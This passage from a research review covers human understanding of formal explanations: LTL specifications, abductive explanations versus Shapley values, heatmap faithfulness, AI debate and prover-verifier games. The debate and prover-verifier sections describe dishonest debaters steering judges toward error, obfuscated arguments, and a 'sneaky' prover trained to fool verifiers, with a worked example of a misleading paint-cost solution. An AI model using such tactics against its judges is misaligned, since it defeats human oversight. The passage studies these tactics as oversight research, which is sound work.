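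The reading scores from Greenman and colleagues are better than the validation scores from Siu and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Greenman and colleagues asked people with some training what short formulas meant, whereas Siu and colleagues asked a mostly untrained group what would follow from a specification in a particular game. A person can paraphrase a formula correctly and still overlook a losing plan that it allows.

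Experts also make these errors. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) includes a survey, mainly about a variant of LTL for finite sequences, conducted at a research symposium on temporal logic. Respondents got about 20 per cent of the descriptions and 34 per cent of the formulas wrong. But in the same work, a class that had just had a lecture on LTL answered 92 per cent of the standard LTL questions correctly.

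### Practice, pictures and examples

Siu did not want to abandon formal specifications as explanations, but he told MIT News that the way people see and use them needs much more work. Several groups have since tried to improve either how people see specifications or how they use them.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people validate specifications better when they have to work through examples. Its 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar grid game, choosing only between "valid" and "invalid". One group simply answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

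Accuracy was 62 per cent without the drawing exercise, 66 per cent with it, and 67 per cent with both the exercise and the software's feedback. These differences were not statistically significant, although the drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rise from 45 per cent in the earlier experiment therefore comes mostly from having two possible answers instead of three.

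A weakness in the exercise may explain the result. One losing path proves that a specification is invalid, but drawing three winning paths does not rule out a losing one. When the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the constraints well enough to find examples, but had not found a losing path. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict accuracy in this experiment, so the affirmation bias did not clearly recur.

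Results are more encouraging for narrower tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, an interface that lets people use temporal logic to ask about an agent's behaviour. Participants with no training in logic were highly successful at interpreting and writing queries, though some ignored the constraints on the agent's path. These tasks involve describing a behaviour of interest, which is easier than ruling out every harmful one.

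*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free training website that chooses exercises based on each learner's likely misconceptions. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The paper reports no comparison with people who learned without the website, so these figures do not show how much it helps.

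In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026), language models write a formula with a short explanation linking each part to the original requirement. The paper also discusses drawing formulas as timelines. Such explanations may be clearer than the indented text that Siu and colleagues used, but that text brought no significant gain, so researchers would need to test the new explanations on readers.

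*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, the most promising recent tool, which lets people check a formula without reading it. A user describes a requirement in English, and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK then computes examples that some versions allow and others rule out, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK normally eliminates a version after two of the user's judgments contradict it. In the case of the light that comes on once, rejecting the sequence in the table above would count against the wrong formula.

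In the LTL test, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of the logic judged sequences for three requirements, without seeing any formulas. Trained people had written the candidate formulas in the two studies by Greenman's group. The novices ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56 per cent), while the trained people had written a correct one 43 per cent of the time in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

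This comparison favours the novices, because their candidates always included a correct formula, while the trained people had to write their own. The light that comes on once was the only individual problem with a significant improvement. PICK also did well in tests on other formal languages, which did include a comparison group. For a policy on who may open accounting documents, 40 per cent of people who read the candidate policies chose correctly, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of those who judged examples. The program finds the awkward cases, a step that participants in the grid games often missed. Even so, 44 per cent of the LTL attempts did not end with the right formula.

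### Proof of a misread statement

The formula alarm → X(stop) has no G in front, so it applies only to the first moment. If the alarm sounds then, the robot must stop at the next moment. If the alarm is silent then, the formula is true whatever happens later, so a model checker can prove that a robot satisfies it even if the robot ignores every later alarm. An operator who reads the formula as "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot stops at the next moment" would wrongly think the proof covers those alarms too. Greenman and colleagues found this misreading with a formula of the same kind, among four of the researchers as well as among students.

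The operator now has a correct proof and a false belief about safety, and may hold the belief more firmly because of the proof. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the proof does not cover how the operator reads the formula. The model checker might not produce a warning either. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, there is no counterexample to find.

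The engineer could check for this misreading by showing the operator a sequence in which the alarm first sounds at moment 5 and the robot keeps moving, then asking whether the formula allows it. An operator who answers "no" has misread the formula, and the proof does not guarantee that the robot will stop in that case.

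## Explanations that are faithful to the model

Some proofs, unlike those in temporal logic, concern a single decision by a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a class such as "permit" or "no permit". Such a proof identifies features of the case that were enough to force the decision. A minimal set of such features is called an abductive explanation. It offers the strongest guarantee of faithfulness because the stated reason provably produces the output. However, the definition does not involve a reader. Baer and colleagues set faithfulness at four exact levels in their time-series experiment to find out how much it matters to readers.

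### Features that force a decision

Let v = (v₁, …, vₘ) be the values of the m features in one case, and let κ be the classifier, so that its output is c = κ(v). A set of features X is sufficient for this output if

∀x ∈ F: (⋀<sub>i∈X</sub> xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) = c,

where F contains every possible combination of values. In words, every case that matches v on the features in X gets the same output, whatever its other features are. A sufficient set is an abductive explanation if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

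Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, work through a classifier with three yes-or-no features:

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃).

To illustrate the formula, suppose Maria's city adopts a new parking rule. Residents of zone 4 (x₁) get a permit if their car is registered at their home address (x₂). People who live elsewhere get one if they have a letter from an employer in the zone (x₃). Maria's neighbour lives in zone 4, his car is registered at his employer's office, and he has such a letter. His case is (1, 0, 1), so the output is 0 and he gets no permit.

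| Features held fixed | Could he still get a permit? |
|---|---|
| Lives in zone 4, car not registered at home | No |
| Lives in zone 4, has a letter | Yes, if his car were registered at home |
| Car not registered at home, has a letter | Yes, if he lived outside zone 4 |
| Any one feature alone | Yes |

His only abductive explanation is therefore that he lives in zone 4 and his car is not registered at home. The letter is irrelevant because letters count only for people who live elsewhere.

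A program can find such a set without trying every combination. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each one in turn. At each step, an automated reasoner searches for a case that matches the remaining features but gets a different output. The program drops the feature only if no such case exists. In the neighbour's case, it can drop the letter but neither of the other two features.

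The guarantee is about the classifier, so it would hold even if the city had recorded the neighbour's address wrongly or the rule were unfair. It also covers every combination of values, including some that never occur. If a classifier used both age and year of birth, the proof would have to allow for a 70-year-old born in 2010, and the explanation might need an extra feature just to exclude such cases. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys work on restricting the proof to inputs that can occur.

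### Proofs and importance scores

More widely used methods, such as LIME and SHAP, score each feature's importance to the output. Marques-Silva objects that such methods carry no guarantee and can produce an explanation that fits both an approved and a declined loan application. The parking rule has the same problem if the neighbour hears only that his car is not registered at home, because that reason also applies to people outside zone 4 who have a letter and do get permits.

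SHAP approximates Shapley values, which divide credit among the players of a game. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the credit is the difference between the output for one case and the average output. Huang and Marques-Silva calculate that x₃, the letter, has a Shapley value of 1/8 in the neighbour's case, although it belongs to no abductive explanation. For an applicant with all three features, (1, 1, 1), x₁ has a value of 0, although it belongs to one of that applicant's two abductive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values give misleading information about which features matter.

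That conclusion depends on what the reader wants to know. If all eight combinations are equally common, half of all applicants get a permit, but three quarters of those with a letter do. The score of 1/8 reflects this general advantage, while the abductive explanation identifies what decided the neighbour's case. The score could therefore be informative about applicants in general and still mislead the neighbour about his own refusal.

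SHAP also often approximates Shapley values poorly. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with those given by exact Shapley values for 3,200 cases from six datasets. SHAP put every pair of features in the right order in only 3.5 per cent of the cases.

### Several valid answers, some of them long

The applicant with all three features gets a permit, and two explanations are valid. One is that she lives in zone 4 and her car is registered at home. The other is that her car is registered at home and she has a letter, which together guarantee a permit wherever she lives. Which one the program returns depends only on which feature it tries to drop first. If she is thinking of moving out of the zone, the second explanation is more useful to her, but the definition does not favour it. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that the number of valid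 explanations for one decision may be exponential.

Researchers usually try to return a small set of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, write that people generally accept small explanations as easier to understand, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) calls it "a typical assumption" in the literature that smaller sets are more useful. But a set from which no feature can be dropped is not always the smallest. One such set might contain ten features while another for the same decision contains three. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest set is intractable for neural networks in general.

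Even the best available set can be long. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) call size arguably the most visible drawback of these explanations and study a version that gives up certainty to be shorter. A set of features is δ-relevant if, when its values are fixed, the output stays the same with probability greater than δ. If all combinations are equally likely, three quarters of applicants whose cars are not registered at home are refused a permit. With δ = 0.7, the neighbour's explanation shrinks to that one fact, but one in four people it applies to would get a permit.

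Methods for large neural networks often guarantee that the output stays the same only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. *FAME* (2026) produces formal explanations for a ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, on a standard set of small images, where exact methods are intractable. Its sets may be larger than necessary, so it also measures how far they could be from a true minimum.

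### Few tests on readers

No published experiment appears to have measured what people understand from abductive explanations of a classifier. Izza and colleagues point out that a decision maker can independently check that such an explanation is correct. With three features, this means reading a table of eight rows, but with hundreds, the decision maker has to rely on software. Even someone who has checked the explanation may not know how the classifier treats other cases. The neighbour's explanation covers only two of the eight possible cases under the parking rule. Someone who concluded from it that a permit always requires a car registered at home would wrongly predict a refusal for a commuter with a letter.

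Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) ran the closest test in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, using explanations derived from logical rules. Participants saw examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti with explanations. They then classified six new specimens of each kind without explanations, such as by deciding whether a cactus grows slowly. Some explanations gave the full chain of reasons. Others left out details that made no difference among the cases in the study, grouped equivalent details together (as in "water or mud"), or did both.

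Grouping improved accuracy compared with the full explanations, but removing details did not. People whose explanations combined the two methods answered faster than those given either full explanations or grouping alone, so Saribatur and colleagues credit the speed to removal. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper gives a final sample of 99, but its group sizes add up to 97. Only 15 of these people saw explanations with removal alone, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

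Removing details in this way is related to finding a minimal set, but not the same. In the paper's flower example, the rule requires spiky leaves. Saribatur and colleagues drop this condition because every flower in the set has spiky leaves, but an abductive explanation that covers all possible flowers would have to keep it. The experiment suggests that shortening a logical explanation can save readers time without making them more accurate.

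Two older studies support similarly limited conclusions. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that almost every increase in complexity slowed readers, but that extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated variables did. The number of features alone is therefore a crude measure of difficulty. *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) reports a pilot study of anchors, a heuristic relative of sufficient sets. The anchors in this study were parts of an image, and people identified the original object more accurately when an anchor explained the right label. This shows that the image parts were recognisable, but not that people could predict the classifier's output for another image.

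### Faithfulness scores and useful explanations

For most complex models, developers estimate faithfulness with a score rather than prove it. One common method removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Another compares the region that the explanation highlights with the region known to matter, which usually requires artificial data. Developers use these scores to choose between explanation methods, assuming that a higher score means a better explanation for the user.

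*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 1,150 participants. Participants saw images with the system's outputs, and most also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of each image that had influenced the output. They then predicted the system's output for new images without heatmaps. One comparison group had no explanations, and another saw heatmaps that carried no information about the system. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

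| Task | Scores of six explanation methods | Score of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the system relied on the background | 1.06 to 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Leaves that non-experts find hard to classify | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Photographs, half of which the system had misclassified | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, scored highest on the first task and lowest on the third. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted when a method would help people. Measures of how complex a heatmap looked predicted failures better.

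Baer and colleagues review two other comparisons with similar results. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three heatmap methods in a study with 166 participants. The best method differed depending on whether they used self-reports, performance tests or mathematical scores.

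These studies compared existing methods, whose heatmaps differ in detail and appearance as well as faithfulness. A more faithful heatmap may help less because it is harder to read, which would hide any benefit of faithfulness. The differences in faithfulness were often small, too. Three earlier experiments varied faithfulness directly, but only by comparing correct explanations with clearly wrong ones. They measured how well people performed a task with an AI's help, so the harm they found from wrong explanations could have come from misplaced trust instead of misunderstanding.

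### Four levels of faithfulness

Baer and colleagues varied the heatmap's faithfulness and kept everything else about it the same. Each participant saw curves of 200 points. Most of each curve was random movement, but one stretch of 30 points contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B). The random movement produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. They still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

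At 100 per cent faithfulness, the heatmap highlighted the right stretch. For the 85, 70 and 55 per cent levels, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only that share of it overlapped the right stretch. Each participant saw only one level, and the heatmaps stayed visible during the test. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5.

| Faithfulness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Stated the rule correctly |
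|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

The researchers planned five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell at the lower level and whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more (0.10 is two extra errors on the 20 test questions).

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
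|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Lower |
| 55% with 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Lower |
| 70% with 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Lower |
| 55% with 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | No drop of 0.10 or more |

The experiment by Baer and colleagues therefore shows that a large loss of faithfulness harms prediction, but it leaves open whether a 15-point loss does, even with 51 people in each group. This may help explain the earlier results, since Colin and colleagues had only about 30 people in each group for each task.

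Baer and colleagues interpret the lack of a further drop below 70 per cent as a sign of a threshold. But accuracy at 70 per cent was already only 0.044 above chance. A further drop of 0.10 would have meant doing worse than guessing, so the test could hardly have found one. The curve may be flat below 70 per cent simply because these participants were already close to guessing.

### Two groups of participants

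At 100 per cent faithfulness, average accuracy was 0.690, but some participants predicted the AI very well while others stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored 0.8 or more, which meant getting at least 16 of the 20 test questions right. At 70 and 55 per cent faithfulness, nobody scored above 0.75. Lower faithfulness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

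Even with a proof of faithfulness, users of such heatmaps would at best be in the same position as the 100 per cent group, where more than half the participants scored below 0.8. Abductive explanations might do better, because they state the values that forced the output, while a heatmap only shows where to look. They might also do worse if they are long, and only a test on people could settle the question.

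Among the 23 high scorers, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly, 12 scored at least 0.8. At 85 per cent faithfulness, only eight of the 17 who stated the rule scored that high. The other nine may have known what to look for but misjudged curves on which the highlight was slightly out of place. Coding short written answers is also imprecise, and the two coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

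The experiment does not show why so many people failed with fully faithful heatmaps. One clue is that 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. *CoAX* also found that some people given tables of importance scores learned patterns in the scores and ignored the values those scores referred to. Such readers may need help with the format before more faithful explanations can benefit them.

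### Feeling informed at 55 per cent

Participants also rated whether they understood how the AI worked, and 59 per cent of those with fully faithful heatmaps agreed that they did. This share fell by about a third, to 40 per cent when the heatmaps were 70 per cent faithful and 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent faithful. Accuracy above chance fell by more than three quarters, from 0.190 to 0.044 and 0.025. More than a third of the people with the least faithful heatmaps therefore believed they understood an AI that their group predicted barely better than chance. Conversational explanations can also leave people overconfident.

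Even with fully faithful heatmaps, the ratings were informative for only some people. Among those who scored at least 0.8, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, from 0.21 to 0.33. Among the rest, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, so a high rating did not indicate better prediction. These were exploratory analyses of groups of 23 and 28 people, and the exact figures are uncertain.

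Other experiments found that ratings can miss differences between explanations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to identify an AI agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. Two kinds received similar ratings for ease and understanding, but participants' accuracy differed by about 20 per cent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that explanations people could act on improved their performance, but a survey alone might have suggested that placebo explanations were just as good.

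### Limits of the heatmap experiment

Baer and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so they cannot tell whether the heatmaps at 70 and 55 per cent misled people or gave them too little information to use. The task was short, with a median of about 12 minutes, and tested only heatmaps on artificial curves. Heatmaps from real methods may contain errors other than a sideways shift, and nobody knows where those methods would fall on the experiment's scale.

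The simulated AI always classified the curves correctly, so a faithful explanation was also a correct account of the task. Real models can rely on irrelevant features, as the husky classifier did when it used the background. A faithful explanation of such a model accurately describes bad reasoning, and a user who trusts the explanation may learn the wrong rule for telling huskies from wolves. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately.

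*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examines more realistic decisions. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, worked with different versions of Shapley values in a fraud-detection system over 3,735 recorded interactions. Common evaluation scores did not match how well people decided. According to the paper, using these scores to choose explanations risks favouring ones that encourage people to accept the system's output without improving their decisions. Because the study measured decisions, it cannot show whether the analysts misunderstood the explanations or understood them and still relied too much on the system.

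## AI debate and its human judges

Like the study of fraud analysts, AI debate is about decisions. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system and, unlike the explainee in DR-Arg, does not have to argue. The theorems about debate give conditions under which the verdict is correct, but do not cover what the judge understands afterwards.

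In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to evaluate directly. Two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

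### Counting the primes up to 16

One example of AI debate is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice has to count the primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but she claims there are seven. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he says is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
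|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at every stage, and then whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but if her total is wrong and her counts add up, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob could not have won. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes 20 stages, and the judge still tests only one number.

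### Optimal play and an accurate judge

Irving and colleagues prove a general result by replacing the human judge with a fast program H, which reads the question q and the debate and outputs true or false. The answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = true.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ and a further statement for every reply Bob could make, and so on until H rules in her favour. The theorem is that for every problem in the class PSPACE, there is a judge H for which optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same kind of judge could handle only problems whose answers have a short, checkable proof.

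Optimal play means that Alice and Bob always find the best available statement, however much computation it takes. If Bob cannot work out which half of the range is wrong, Alice may win with a lie. The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the last step. A judge who thinks that 15 is prime will rule for Alice even though Bob has made no mistakes. A dishonest debater can steer the debate towards steps that the judge is likely to get wrong, so a judge who is right about most steps may still give many wrong verdicts.

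Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and regard whether people can judge debates as an empirical question. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. The judge in their experiment was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and they left formal tests with people to later work.

### Later theorems

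In much of the later theory, researchers try to avoid assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol in which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing time. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check.

Debaters can avoid this by splitting a claim into parts and examining only one, as Alice and Bob do, but then a dishonest debater can split an easy question into very hard parts. The opponent may be unable to find the false part, even if both debaters know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice splits the claim, and Bob estimates the probability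 that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw where neither debater can find it, Bob can give low estimates, and she cannot reliably show that any estimate is unreasonable.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities change slightly. The protocol therefore rejects some correct but unstable arguments. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier version's definition of stability.

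The 2025 guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves one for each individual question in the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper's example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so at least a quarter of the papers on her list do not belong there. Each paper Bob picks at random from the list gives him at least a 25 per cent chance of exposing her, and ten picks give him about a 94 per cent chance. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false entry could overturn it, and random picks would probably miss that entry. Bob can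 then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice's computation has about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) elementary logical steps, and she writes down the result of each one. Bob names a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the step, its two input bits and its one-bit result, for a total of 23 bits.

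Li and colleagues say that all earlier theory treats human judgment as an oracle, which the debaters and the judge can consult but whose workings they cannot use, and they prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better than theirs. Their model takes the oracle's answers to the small questions as the truth. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small question, the protocol can therefore work as proved and still pass their mistake on to the verdict.

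### Experiments with human judges

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Three papers make this comparison with human judges: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the table, arrows show the judges' accuracy before and after.

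| Experiment | Judges | What the judges lacked | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also acted as debaters | The story in question | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Expert knowledge of Covid-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | Expert knowledge of the topic | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

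Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages, while the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Nearly all the judges began close to 50 per cent certainty, so debate helped them a great deal. These figures came from human debaters, many of them from a university debate team. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate did no better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later found that language models acting as judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

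Rahman and colleagues chose judges who already had opinions about Covid-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. GPT-4o argued both sides of specific factual claims. Consultancy did the most harm when a wrong consultant contradicted a judge who was right. In 140 such sessions, only 49 per cent of the judges kept the right answer. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy among judges with mainstream beliefs, but a smaller one among sceptical judges that was not statistically significant. Judges were overconfident after both formats, though less so after debate.

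The newest experiment, by Carro and colleagues, is from October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and each person judged one debate. The published percentages imply that 38 of the 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 after it, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy did not improve judges' accuracy.

This result is weaker than it first appears, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. If that low score was partly bad luck, the group would probably have improved somewhat on a second attempt even without a debate. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without a debate or consultation. After the sessions, the debate group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly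 −6 to 24 points, so the experiment does not establish whether people are more accurate after a debate than after a consultation.

Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to confident ones. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve the results further. The results for AI judges were mixed. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

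Stronger debaters might help human judges more. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. But stronger debaters might also get better at exploiting the judge's mistakes. None of the three experiments used a protocol that narrows a dispute to one checkable step. The judges had to weigh whole arguments, so their scores do not show how accurate people would be in the debates that the theorems describe.

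### Solutions written to be checked

Prover-verifier training has a similar aim to debate but involves no exchange of arguments. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to recognise correct ones. The prover alternates between a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution and becomes harder to fool, while the helpful prover learns to write solutions that a weak checker can verify.

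The ideal result is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has these properties exactly when it is in a certain kind of equilibrium. They acknowledge that real language models do not fit the theorem's assumptions. The verifier in the theorem is also not a person.

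Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgments about whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that readers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. When the researchers used prover-verifier training instead, readers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, readers could check the trained prover's solutions just as well as they could check the untrained prover's, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

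The prover trained to write checkable solutions still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to reduce this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form with the same answer. Even if the rewritten solution is easy to check, it need not reflect how the first model found the answer.

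Readers also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This finding is less certain because it comes from a pilot with only ten people. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Right verdicts and understanding

A judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the reasons for it. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Alice and Bob agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never seen these terms can tell that she is contradicting herself and rule for Bob. But the judge could not explain what a functor is or answer another question in category theory. Similarly, the judge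 of the prime debate learns that 15 is not prime but does not learn which numbers up to 16 are prime.

People can also follow an argument and judge it wrongly. In one of the sneaky prover's solutions, two flatmates split the cost of paint for rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas to get 1,150, divides by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. But 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. A reader could follow every step, describe the method correctly and use it for another flat, but still approve the wrong answer.

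The main results of the three debate experiments concern accuracy and confidence, not comprehension. The study by Carro and colleagues came closest to testing comprehension in another condition, where people judged a different claim from the one they had seen debated. For example, after a debate on whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Of these judges, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing. Someone could also get the question about the accident right by remembering that such aircraft existed, without knowing any of the arguments.

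Even in a debate that ends in a correct verdict, the debaters choose which true things to mention and how to frame them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use these choices to influence what else the judge believes.

### When a verdict is enough

For many purposes, people need only a reliable verdict. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the judge's understanding has no further use. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI system that proposes a large change to some software. A second system says the change contains a fault, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the company is running. An engineer can look this up quickly without reading the rest of the code. If the engineer had to understand the whole change, the debate would save little time. Kirchner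 and colleagues also argue that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high.

This defence works only if the verdict is reliable. Looking up a version number is close to the kind of step the theorems assume a judge gets right. Judging a scientific controversy is much harder, and people in the two newest experiments with AI debaters were still wrong about 30 and 42 per cent of the time.

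The defence also depends on what the person wants to do. If Maria only wants to know whether the parking office applied its rules correctly, a reliable verdict is enough to help her decide whether to appeal. If she wants to know what she would have to change to get a permit, she needs the reasons.

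## Conversational explanations designed from human dialogue

People usually get reasons from one another by asking, and they ask again if the answer does not help. Some researchers therefore base the rules of an explanation dialogue on studies of how people explain things in conversation, instead of starting with a theorem about an idealised listener. These rules may suit people better, but researchers still need to test whether people understand the explanations, because even a natural conversation can leave someone confused.

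### A protocol from 398 dialogues

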